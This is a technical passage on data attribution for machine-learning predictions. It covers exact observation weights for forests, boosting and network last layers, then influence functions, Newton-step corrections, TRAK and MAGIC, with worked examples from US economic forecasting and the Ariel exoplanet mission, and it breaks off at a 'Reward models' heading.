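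The weights can be used to judge predictions as well as to explain them. For each test trade, a user can calculate a weighted average of the model's errors on the training trades before the true price is known. This average was 36.67 for one badly wrong prediction, about twice the 18.27 for the training set as a whole, and 7.23 for one accurate prediction. Two cases are weak evidence, but actual errors across the test set also tended to rise with this score.

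### Gradient boosting with squared error

Boosting is harder because each tree fits the residuals of the earlier trees. The model starts from the average outcome. Each new tree then groups the observations into leaves, and the model adds each leaf's mean residual, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$ (often about 0.1), to the predictions for that leaf. An observation's outcome therefore enters the starting average, every later residual and every later leaf mean.

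Geertsema and Lu trace each outcome through this chain with a method they call AXIL (additive explanations with instance loadings). Let $W_t$ be the matrix that replaces every entry of a list with the average of its leaf in tree $t$. The predictions for the training set after $t$ trees are

$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{y}_{t-1} + \eta\,W_t\,(y - \hat{y}_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the earlier predictions are already weighted sums, $\hat{y}_{t-1} = K_{t-1}y$, where row $i$ of $K_{t-1}$ contains the weights for prediction $i$. (These matrices contain observation weights, unlike the kernel matrix above.) Substituting and collecting the terms in $y$ gives $\hat{y}_t = K_t y$ with

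$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \eta\,W_t\,(I - K_{t-1}).$$

Every prediction starts as the average outcome, so every entry of $K_0$ is $1/n$. The recursion then gives exact weights after any number of trees. Geertsema and Lu credit a 2003 paper by Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu with the underlying result that squared-error boosting is linear in the outcomes when its building blocks are. They also prove that no other fixed matrix reproduces the predictions for every possible set of outcomes, which rules out other splits, such as the one by $\alpha_i$ in kernel ridge regression.

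The paper's appendix gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It uses two trees, a learning rate of 1/2 and four observations with outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tree 1 groups observation 1 with 2 and observation 3 with 4. Tree 2 groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

The average outcome is 2.5, so the residuals are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The leaf means in tree 1 are −1 and 1. Adding half of these to the average gives predictions of 2, 2, 3 and 3. The new residuals are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and their leaf means in tree 2 are −0.5 for observations 1 and 3 and 0.5 for observations 2 and 4. Adding half of these gives final predictions of 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25.

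The weights behind the prediction for observation 1 change as follows.

| Stage | Weight of $y_1$ | Weight of $y_2$ | Weight of $y_3$ | Weight of $y_4$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| After tree 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 |
| After tree 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.75 |

Tree 2 adds half the average of residuals 1 and 3. Each residual is an outcome minus a prediction that already depends on all four outcomes. As weights on those outcomes, residual 1 is (5/8, −3/8, −1/8, −1/8) and residual 3 is (−1/8, −1/8, 5/8, −3/8). Half their average is (1/8, −1/8, 1/8, −1/8), and adding this to the middle row of the table gives the last row.

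The subtraction inside each residual also makes negative weights possible. Observation 4 never shares a leaf with observation 1, and its weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8 to 0 as the trees remove its share of the starting average. Trees can also remove more than that share, which makes the weight negative. With a learning rate of 1, the same two trees give weights of 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. With the original rate of 1/2, a third tree with the same leaves as tree 1 would push the weight of $y_4$ to −1/16. In the forecasts of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, which use small learning rates, the negative weights from boosting were so small that they hardly differed from a forest's zero weights.

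The same applies to a new query, because it also lands in one leaf of every tree and receives that leaf's mean residual. The weights for each prediction sum to one, and each column of the matrix also sums to one when every tree uses all the observations.

### One explanation without the full matrix

The recursion calculates the weights for all $n$ training predictions together, in a matrix that would take up 8 terabytes for a million observations. Explaining a single prediction requires only one row of this matrix. Running the recursion forwards on a single list produces a column, the effects of one outcome on every prediction. Geertsema and Lu get a row by going through the trees in reverse.

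The backward pass keeps two lists: the weights, which start at zero, and a remainder $h$, which starts with a 1 for the observation in question and zeros elsewhere. Working from the last tree to the first, the algorithm averages $h$ within each leaf, multiplies the averages by the learning rate, adds the result to the weights and subtracts it from $h$. Finally, it adds the average of what is left in $h$ to every weight, to account for the average outcome from which boosting started.

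For observation 1 in the example, $h$ starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). Averaging it within the leaves of tree 2 and halving gives (1/4, 0, 1/4, 0), which is added to the weights and subtracted from $h$, leaving $h$ at (3/4, 0, −1/4, 0). The same step with tree 1 gives (3/16, 3/16, −1/16, −1/16) and brings the weights to (7/16, 3/16, 3/16, −1/16). The average of the remaining $h$ is 1/16, and adding it to each weight gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the same row as before.

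The reverse order works because the recursion is equivalent to $K_t = (I - \eta W_t)K_{t-1} + \eta W_t$, where the last tree's factor, $I - \eta W_t$, multiplies $K_{t-1}$ from the left. Extracting a row also means multiplying from the left, so the calculation starts with the last tree and uses the modified list for the tree before it.

Each tree requires one sweep through the data, so the time to explain one prediction is proportional to the number of trees times the number of observations. The algorithm uses only the learning rate and a record of which leaf each observation fell into, not input values or gradients. With 100 trees on simulated data, computing exact weights for 10 predictions on a single desktop processor took 11.8 seconds for one million observations and 121 seconds for 10 million. Computing the complete matrix took 542 seconds for only 30,000 observations. In Geertsema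 and Lu's comparison, AXIL was also faster than three rival methods on all 20 datasets.

### Where exactness ends for boosting

Boosting has exact weights if the starting prediction and every later update are linear in the outcomes. Some common settings preserve this linearity. A penalty on squared leaf values only shrinks each leaf mean by a fixed factor. Training each tree on a random subset of the data also preserves linearity, but calculating the weights then requires a record of which observations each tree used. The popular boosting library LightGBM does not expose that record, so Geertsema and Lu's code does not support such sampling.

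A penalty on the absolute size of the leaf values breaks the exact split into training outcomes, because it sets small leaf means to zero. Replacing squared error with absolute error also breaks it, because boosting then fits its trees to the signs of the residuals. The sign is +1 whether a house sold for 80 thousand or 500 thousand dollars more than the model predicted, and multiplying the outcome by a fixed weight cannot reproduce that. The Huber loss, which treats large errors like absolute error, and the quantile loss, which is used to predict a percentile, break the split for similar reasons.

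Boosted trees trained with log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, start from a score that is not a weighted sum of the training labels. This score is the logarithm of the number of positive cases divided by the number of negative ones. With three cases, one positive gives log(1/2) ≈ −0.69, whichever case is positive. In a weighted sum of 0/1 labels, every label would therefore need the weight −0.69, and two positives would give −1.39 instead of the actual log 2 ≈ 0.69. Later trees could cancel the discrepancy, but only by coincidence. A random forest classifier avoids the problem because its predicted probability is an average of labels.

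### The last layer of a neural network

The final layer of a neural network for regression is normally linear. The earlier layers turn the inputs $x$ into derived features $\Psi(x)$, and the final layer multiplies them by coefficients and adds up the results. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the final layer is a linear regression on these features, and the ridge formula gives its observation weights.

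Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this to obtain weights for a trained network. They pass the training data through the network, record the values $\Psi(X)$ that reach the last layer, and fit a ridge regression of the outcomes on them. The weights for a query are

$$w(x)' = \Psi(x)\Psi(X)'\left(\Psi(X)\Psi(X)' + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

If a network were trained to the global minimum with no penalty, its last layer would be a least-squares fit to its features, and the weights on the training outcomes would be exact. In practice, forecasters stop training early and switch off random neurons during training, so the last layer does not reach that solution. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty on a linear model, so Goulet Coulombe and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ at which the auxiliary regression best matches the network's own predictions. The match was always better than 99%,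 and the search took under two seconds. For an average of several networks, they average the weights.

That is good evidence that the auxiliary regression produces the same forecasts as the network, but weaker evidence about the weights, because many different sets of weights on about 200 quarters can add up to the same forecast.

Geertsema and Lu prove that ordinary networks trained from end to end have no fixed weights at all. The reason is visible in a network with one input and two coefficients, $\hat{y} = abx$. Suppose both coefficients start at 1, the only training observation has $x = 1$ and outcome $y$, and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves both coefficients to $0.9 + 0.1y$. The prediction at $x = 1$ is now

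$$(0.9 + 0.1y)^2 = 0.81 + 0.18y + 0.01y^2.$$

Raising $y$ from 1 to 2 adds 0.21 to the prediction, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.23. No constant weight on $y$ fits both increases, because the outcome changes two layers that the prediction multiplies together. The curved activation functions that networks apply between layers also produce this effect.

The theorem is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because its definition of an "ordinary" network requires that later training steps do not happen to cancel the nonlinearity, and the proof relies mostly on this requirement. The argument explains how the nonlinearity arises and gives good reason to expect it in practice.

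It also doesn't contradict the last-layer construction. If training had changed only $b$ in the small network, the prediction would have been $0.9 + 0.1y$, with a constant weight of 0.1 on the outcome. Geertsema and Lu explicitly exempt networks of this kind, in which only the last layer learns from the outcomes. Last-layer weights describe how the finished network combines past outcomes, given the features it has learned, but not how the forecast would change if the whole network had been trained on a different outcome.

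### The outcomes also chose the structure

A tree's prediction can be split exactly into training outcomes if the tree's structure is held fixed. However, a tree-growing algorithm chooses its splits by how well they separate high outcomes from low ones, so each outcome affects a prediction through both the leaf averages and the choice of leaves, and the exact weights cover only the averages.

In a tree with a single split, changing one outcome can change the weights on the others. Suppose four observations at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 have outcomes 1, 2, 5 and 6. The best split separates the first two from the last two, so the prediction at x = 2 is 1.5, with weights of 1/2 on the first two outcomes. According to these weights, raising the second outcome from 2 to 6 should raise the prediction by 2, to 3.5. But if we refit the tree, the best split now separates the first observation from the other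 three, and the prediction at x = 2 rises to 17/3 ≈ 5.67. The first observation's weight drops from 1/2 to zero, although the observation itself hasn't changed. As long as the second outcome stays below about 3.4, the split stays the same and the weights give the right prediction.

How much the weights leave out depends on how large a part the outcomes played in building the model.

| Model | What the weights take as given | How outcomes shaped it |
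|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing except the inputs | Not at all |
| Kernel ridge regression | The kernel, its width and $\lambda$ | Through tuning, if the analyst tuned them on the data |
| Random forest | The splits in every tree | Each split separates high outcomes from low ones |
| Boosting with squared error | The splits in every tree | Each split separates high residuals from low ones |
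| Neural network, last layer | All earlier layers | Training adjusted them to fit the outcomes |

Geertsema and Lu describe an AXIL weight as the sensitivity of the fitted model to one training outcome. They state that it doesn't measure the effect of leaving an observation out or of retraining. The split is exact only for the arithmetic of a model that has already been fitted.

### Forecasts as mixtures of past quarters

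Goulet Coulombe and colleagues calculated weights for seven kinds of model that forecast the US economy. For forecasts made since the pandemic, the models were trained on quarterly data from 1961 to 2019. The paper compares the models by treating each set of weights as a portfolio and reporting a few summary figures. Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the largest 5% of weights. The short position is the sum of the negative weights, and leverage is the sum of all the weights.

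Some inflation forecasts for the third quarter of 2020 were as low as −5%, while actual inflation was 4.5%. All the models gave too much weight to the Great Recession, but they went wrong in different ways. A neural network gave a weight of more than 20% to the first quarter of 2009 and nearly 10% to the last quarter of 2001. Its weights summed to 3.18 instead of 1, which amplified the effect of these quarters. Ridge regression also gave negative weights to the inflation surge of the late 1970s, treating early 2020 as its opposite, so the high inflation of that period lowered the forecast. A second network, with a simple theory of inflation built into its structure, made the same mistake. Without the implausible contributions, neither of these last two models would have forecast negative inflation.

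Negative weights were largest in a linear model that condenses the predictors into four factors. In that quarter they summed to −18.78 and the positive weights to almost 20, so the forecast was a small difference between two very large sums. According to slides that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues presented in March 2026, this model's typical inflation error from 2020 to early 2024 was 4.3 times that of a simple autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent values. Boosting's typical error was 0.8 times that of the autoregression.

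In early 2021, economists disagreed about whether the rise in inflation would last, and the models' forecasts differed too. For the first quarter, most models spread their weights almost evenly and predicted inflation close to the long-run average of 3.6%, when the actual figure was 4%. Ridge regression predicted about 2%, a continuation of the 2010s. Only kernel ridge regression and the theory-based network drew on the 1970s. The network gave weight to one of that decade's two inflation surges, while kernel ridge regression gave weight to both and its prediction was too high. A quarter later, the theory-based network drew on both surges and correctly forecast about 5%. The plain network gave the 1970s almost no weight and missed by 7.5 percentage points. By the time inflation peaked in the second quarter of 2022, every model except ridge regression relied heavily on the 1970s.

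Models can also make similar forecasts using different parts of the historical data. The plain network and the factor model made nearly the same forecast for the sharp rise in unemployment in early 2009. The network's forecast drew on similarities to every major recession in its training data. The factor model relied on the years before the mid-1980s, and much of its forecast came from negative weights on periods of low unemployment. Someone comparing only the two forecasts could mistake them for independent support for the same explanation.

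A prediction based on a plausible analogy can still be wrong. In the third quarter of 2022, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates quickly, most of the models predicted zero or negative growth over the following two quarters. The forest and the plain network gave heavy weight to the 2008 financial crisis and to earlier periods of rapid rate rises, much the same comparison a worried economist would have made. The economy did not contract in early 2023.

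Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst who saw the weights in time could have discounted the bad comparisons of 2020 and trusted the good ones of 2021. This is easier to say with hindsight, because nothing in the weights shows that the analogy with the 1970s was right and the one with past rate rises was wrong. The paper does not test whether forecasters do better when they see such weights. The weights also have no error margins (the 2026 slides list confidence bands as future work), so it is unclear how much a 20% weight on one quarter would change if the training data were slightly different.

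*LGB+*, a more recent paper by Goulet Coulombe alone, partly diagnoses the false alarm. Its model mixes boosted trees with small linear updates. One version alternates on a fixed schedule between a block of trees and a regression of the current residuals on the single variable most correlated with them. A one-variable regression is also linear in the residuals, so the AXIL recursion still applies, with that regression's hat matrix in place of $W_t$. Adding up the changes from the linear steps and the tree steps separately splits every observation weight into a linear part and a tree part. A forecaster can then see whether a past quarter's weight comes from a straight-line relationship or from the trees grouping that quarter with the present. Another version chooses between a tree and a linear update at every step. The same split should be possible there, but Goulet Coulombe has not yet implemented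 it.

The forecasts split in the same way in both versions. Between 2007 and 2019, the competing version's error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 33% lower than an autoregression's, and most of the improvement came from the linear part. After the pandemic, the linear part worsened forecasts of several measures of real activity. One cause was the production of nondurable materials, which usually falls before recessions and signalled one after the rate rises of 2022. Goulet Coulombe admits that the division is only indicative, because trees can also pick up linear relationships.

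Goulet Coulombe and colleagues expect to learn little from reading individual weights in a large cross-section. The bond-pricing forest illustrates the problem, since even a close approximation of one prediction involves about 500 trades. Rosaler and colleagues instead plot the weighted distribution of past returns, which shows whether the trades behind a prediction had similar returns. The returns were tightly bunched for the accurate prediction and widely spread for the inaccurate one.

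## How is influence estimated when no exact weights exist?

An ordinary neural network has no fixed weights on its training outcomes, but it still has removal effects, and measuring each one requires retraining the model. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the model already trained. It calculates how fast the prediction starts to change as an observation's weight in training changes, then extrapolates to a weight of zero, assuming the rate stays constant.

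### From a change in weight to a change in prediction

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\ell_j(\theta)$ the loss on observation $j$, for example half its squared error. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss. Now give observation $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

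Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original fit, and $\varepsilon = -1$ deletes the observation. At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. This equation holds for every $\varepsilon$, so both sides can be differentiated at $\varepsilon = 0$. The sum changes only because the parameters move, which contributes $H\,d\hat\theta/d\varepsilon$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The other term contributes $g_i = \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Therefore

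$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

The vector $g_i$ describes how observation $i$ pulls on the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ turns that pull into movement. The parameters move a long way in directions where the total loss is flat and very little where it curves sharply. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's prediction at the query, the chain rule gives

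$$\frac{d\hat{y}(x)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(x)'\,H^{-1}g_i.$$

Deletion corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$, so the estimated removal effect is $+\nabla f(x)'H^{-1}g_i$. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, follow the same derivation using the average loss instead of the total, so deletion corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, but the estimate is the same.

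Much of the machine-learning literature uses the chain rule to estimate an observation's influence on the loss at the query instead of on the prediction. This requires the query's true outcome, which is not yet known when a forecast needs explaining. If the loss is half the squared error, the influence on the loss is the influence on the prediction multiplied by the prediction error (the prediction minus the true outcome). An observation that pushes a prediction up is therefore "harmful" if the prediction is too high and "helpful" if it is too low.

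### The estimate on five observations

For least squares, $g_i = -e_i x_i$ and $H = X'X$, so the estimated effect of removing observation $i$ is $-w_i(x)\,e_i$, the negative of its weight times its residual. The exact formula divides this by $1 - h_i$. For the five observations with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the results at the query x = 5 are as follows.

| x | Leverage | Estimated removal effect | True removal effect |
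|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 0.28 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.92 | +0.15 | +1.92 |

The estimate for the last observation is less than a tenth of the true change. The estimates also rank the observation at x = 4 first, although deleting the one at x = 10 changes the prediction more than six times as much.

The estimate goes wrong because the influence function uses only the slope at a weight of 1, where the prediction barely changes. As the last observation's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, the prediction at x = 5 rises by 0.14. By a weight of 0.1 it has risen by 0.80, and it rises by another 1.12 as the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.

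The derivation keeps $H$ at its full-data value, but the observation at x = 10 contributes 45 of the 50 units of squared distance that determine the loss's curvature with respect to the slope. Without that observation the loss is much flatter, so the same gradient moves the line much further. For least squares the missing factor, $1/(1 - h_i)$, is never below 1, so the estimate always has the right sign but is too small. It is least accurate for high-leverage observations, which an analyst most needs to find.

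### What fails in a neural network

The derivation also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, that training has reached a unique minimum, and that the Hessian is invertible. Least squares usually satisfies all three assumptions, but neural networks generally don't.

In the small network $\hat{y} = abx$, for example, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best fit is a curve of parameter pairs. The loss is flat along that curve, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist. Larger networks have many such flat directions. Developers also tend to stop training before the slopes of the loss reach zero, so the equation that starts the derivation does not hold. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions at that point.

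Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual workaround. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network as if its output were linear in its parameters near their current values. This matrix never curves downwards. Adding a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal, called damping, guarantees an inverse. With squared error, the estimate becomes

$$-\nabla f(x)'\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla f(x_i)\,e_i,$$

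which has the form of ridge regression, with the network's slopes $\nabla f(x_i)$ in place of the inputs. The price is an arbitrary choice, because the scores depend on $\lambda$ and the data do not determine its correct value.

The size of $G$ is another obstacle, since a million parameters give it a trillion entries. LiSSA never builds the matrix and instead approximates the product of its inverse and a vector through repeated small updates, often thousands. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and splits that layer's part of the matrix into two small factors that are quick to invert.

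Influence scores rest on many approximations, so whether they still predict the effect of retraining has to be tested. Zhu and Cangelosi trained models on random halves of four image-classification datasets and compared the models' outputs with those predicted from influence scores. The rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.50, which is clearly better than chance but too weak to support a statement such as "without this observation the forecast would have been 2% lower".

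### Newton steps and rescaled influence

The error from high leverage has a fairly simple repair. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and jumping to the quadratic's minimum. To estimate a removal effect, an analyst starts at $\hat\theta$ and takes one such step on the loss without observation $i$. All the slopes together sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the slope of the remaining loss is $-g_i$ and the step leads to

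$$\hat\theta + H_{(-i)}^{-1}\,g_i,$$

where $H_{(-i)}$ is the Hessian without observation $i$. The influence function uses $H$ there, and nothing else differs. For least squares the loss is already quadratic, so one step lands exactly on the refitted model and gives the correct 1.92 for the observation at x = 10.

The drawback is a new matrix inverse for every deletion. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid it for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models, in which each observation adds only a simple term to the Hessian. For these models, the Newton step for one observation is its ordinary influence divided by $1 - h_i$, with a suitably generalised leverage. In logistic regression, which predicts a probability $p_i$ for each observation,

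$$h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\,x_i'H^{-1}x_i.$$

The same inverse is used for every observation, and the extra running time was negligible in all the reported experiments. Adding the rescaled values of a group's members estimates the effect of removing the group, whereas a true Newton step would need a new inverse for each group. This shortcut still has the masking problem. With two copies of the observation at x = 10, the rescaled values sum to 0.16, but deleting both copies moves the prediction by 2.00.

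Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the estimates on five classification tasks with images, sounds and emails. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to fixed features, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, and refitted the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change. The rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step.

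The gap was large when the number of features was close to or above the number of observations, as in a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each. It nearly vanished when observations far outnumbered features, or under a strong ridge penalty, because extra observations and a stronger penalty both lower leverage. So an analyst with 100,000 house sales and 20 features can mostly ignore the correction, except for an occasional outlier such as a mansion unlike the other houses.

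Another experiment added a test image of a car, mislabelled "truck", to the training set. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing it would change the prediction for that same image, so someone using them to find bad data could miss the worst cases.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, later proved how much more accurate the Newton step is than the influence function in logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ observations, where $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. For a single random deletion, the Newton step's error in the coefficients scales as $d/n^2$ and the influence function's as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence function's error is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or roughly ten for 100 features. They call the setting a deliberately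 simple toy model. The result does not cover neural networks, where flat directions and unfinished training cause the same problems for the Newton step as for the influence function.

### Exoplanet spectra for the Ariel mission

All of those tests used classifiers. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (Grens, Simões and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to a regressor for Ariel, a planned European Space Agency space telescope. Ariel will observe about 1,000 planets as they pass in front of their stars. The amount of starlight a planet's atmosphere blocks at each wavelength carries information about its gases. The regressor uses the measured dimming over time to predict a spectrum of 55 numbers, one per wavelength channel. Computing the loss requires the true spectrum, which nobody will know for real planets, so the team estimates influence on the prediction instead.

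The model is an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training fits only the output layer, by ridge regression. This removes the usual difficulties because the loss is quadratic, the minimum is unique, and the Hessian depends only on the hidden-layer values and the penalty. Each predicted number is also exactly a weighted sum of the training outcomes, by the ridge formula for a network's last layer. The influence of a training spectrum is its weight in that sum times its residual, again with the sign reversed.

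The training data are simulations of 851 planets, each with ten patterns of dark spots on its star. Grens and colleagues split the data by planet into five parts and trained on four at a time, about 6,810 samples. Calculating the influences for all five splits took 75 seconds. Retraining without each sample in turn would have taken about 24 hours, so they did it for only five samples per split.

The estimates and the retrained predictions correlated strongly. For a few samples with low leverage, they matched almost exactly. For the rest, the true changes were larger than the estimates and fell along a line steeper than the diagonal. Grens and colleagues attribute this to leverage. This is surely right, because the output layer is a ridge regression on fixed features. With 5,000 neurons and 6,810 samples, the average leverage would be 0.73 without the ridge penalty. Dividing each influence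 by $1 - h_i$ would have given the retrained predictions exactly.

Deleting one sample may also understate how much the model depends on a planet, because nine other simulations of that planet remain in the training set.

The most influential samples were not the most similar ones. For 1,710 test cases, the team compared the predicted spectrum with the spectra of the 50 most influential samples and of the 50 nearest neighbours in the input data. The influential spectra had nearly the same shape as the prediction, with an average dissimilarity of 0.038 against 0.031 for the neighbours. Their magnitudes, however, were about six times as far from the prediction as the neighbours' were, at 0.63 against 0.10. A large residual can make a sample influential even if it looks little like the query, so a list of top influences does not work as a list of similar past cases.

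The paper's most practical result is a score that warns of bad predictions. For each wavelength, Grens and colleagues square every sample's influence, add up the squares and divide by the square of the predicted value. They then average over the 55 channels and take the square root. Squaring stops positive and negative influences from cancelling. The score can be computed without the query's true spectrum, and it is high when the prediction depends heavily on samples that the model fitted badly. Because the test spectra were simulated too, the team could compare the score with the actual errors, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for errors in magnitude and 0.81 for errors in shape. For a boosted version of the model, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.83.

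These correlations are useful for deciding which predictions an astronomer should check first, but the paper does not compare the score with a simpler warning, such as the distance to the nearest training observation. The sum of squared influences is close to a standard estimate of a prediction's variance, so it mainly reflects how much the prediction would vary with a different training set. If the simulator misrepresents real stars in the same way throughout the training set, the residuals will not show the error, and a badly wrong prediction can have a low score.

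### What TRAK gets right and wrong

Most networks train every layer, so the closed form for Ariel's model doesn't apply to them. TRAK, a popular method from 2023, uses approximation to make it apply. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides TRAK into three steps.

1. Linearise the network around its trained parameters. Each observation is then described by the slopes of its prediction with respect to all $d$ parameters, and the network becomes a linear model with these slopes as inputs.
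2. Multiply the slopes by a random matrix to compress them from $d$ numbers to a much smaller number $k$.
3. Apply an approximate leave-one-out formula to the compressed linear model. For squared error, this is the exact removal formula of least squares, including the division by $1 - h_i$.

In practice, TRAK leaves out the division because it hardly affected the results. TRAK also averages the scores over several trained networks and shrinks small scores towards zero.

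Tong and colleagues calculate how much error each step of TRAK introduces when a model has many parameters but even more observations. The error from the leave-one-out formula becomes negligible as the data grow, but the error from linearisation can be as large as the influence itself, both when the query is a copy of the training observation and when the two are unrelated. The exact order in which TRAK ranks observations can therefore differ considerably from the true order.

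The linearised scores still separate strong influences from weak ones. They preserve the large gap between an observation's influence on a copy of itself and its much weaker influence on an unrelated query.

Compression can destroy the gap between an observation's score for its own copy and its scores for unrelated queries. Tong and colleagues prove that compressing from $d$ to $k$ dimensions multiplies the score for the copy by about $k/d$, but the scores for unrelated queries by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is a smaller reduction. The properties of the hat matrix make this plausible for squared error. Leverages add up to the number of columns, so cutting the columns from $d$ to $k$ multiplies the average leverage by $k/d$. Each leverage is also the sum of the squared weights in its row, so the weights on other observations shrink only by the square root of that factor.

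In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of scores among exact copies by the 95th percentile among unrelated pairs. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated pairs score higher than some exact copies. The true influences separated the two groups clearly, with a ratio of 1.66. The ratio fell to 1.42 with 150 compressed dimensions, 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

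TRAK is reasonable for shortlisting observations to inspect, as long as $k$ is not too small. It is much less suited to measuring an observation's influence in dollars or percentage points. The theorems don't cover the common case of networks with more parameters than observations, for which Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis.

### Differentiating through the training run

The methods so far start from a finished model and analyze the minimum it is assumed to have reached. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does not rely on a minimum and instead analyzes the training process. Each training step computes new parameters from the current parameters and a batch of data. If the starting values and the order of the batches are fixed, the final prediction is a function of the observations' weights and can be differentiated with respect to them.

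This calculation can be done by hand for the network $\hat{y} = abx$. Both coefficients start at 1, and the only observation has $x = 1$, outcome 2 and weight $w$. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves both coefficients to $1 + 0.1w$, so the prediction at $x = 1$ is $(1 + 0.1w)^2$. Its derivative at $w = 1$ is 0.22, so the estimated effect of deleting the observation is −0.22. The true effect is −0.21, as the prediction drops from 1.21 to 1. The method does not require the network to be at a minimum, and after one step it is still far from one.

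For a real network, MAGIC works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it reloads the parameters and the batch used there, records how the weights of the observations in that batch affected the prediction through that step, and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. Adding up the records gives the exact derivative for every training observation. An algorithm called REPLAY keeps memory use low by saving only a few of the intermediate states and recomputing the others as needed.

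Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the true loss on test examples with the predicted loss. For an image classifier, the average rank correlation was 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, whereas the TRAK and EK-FAC scores were off by orders of magnitude, which is consistent with the theory of TRAK.

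These numbers describe one trained model. Earlier methods predict the average result over new random starting points and data orders, so some of their errors come from chance in training, which no method could attribute to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that an explanation usually concerns the model in use, not other models that the same training procedure could have produced. That seems the right target for a deployed regressor.

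MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it still estimates the effect of removal by extrapolating linearly from that derivative. It became less accurate as the deleted share rose from 1% to 20%. If the five-point regression were trained to convergence by gradient descent, MAGIC would return about 0.15 for the observation at x = 10, as the classical formula does. Random subsets consist mostly of ordinary observations, so scores of 0.96 are weak evidence of how well the method handles one isolated, high-leverage case.

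MAGIC also requires that small changes in the weights lead to small changes in the derivative. Many standard training recipes lack this property and need adjustment. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this omits the influence of data used in those steps.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on a single processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. However, MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows.

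*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods intended to reduce that computation. One backward pass can compute the influences on a single query or on any weighted combination of queries. Both methods measure the influences on a limited number of chosen combinations, then estimate each query's influences from the results. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values with the smallest total error. SPELL is designed to produce predictions that track retraining equally well for all queries, so that a few queries with very large influences don't dominate.

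For 500 queries on an image classifier, Chen and colleagues report these rank correlations with retraining after deleting 1% of the data.

| Method | Backward passes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 |

SPELL beat all the practical alternatives at these budgets, and the results for a small language model were similar. But with a fifth of MAGIC's computation, it reached only half of MAGIC's accuracy. Someone who needs to explain a single important forecast is still better off running a full backward pass.

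### Reward models

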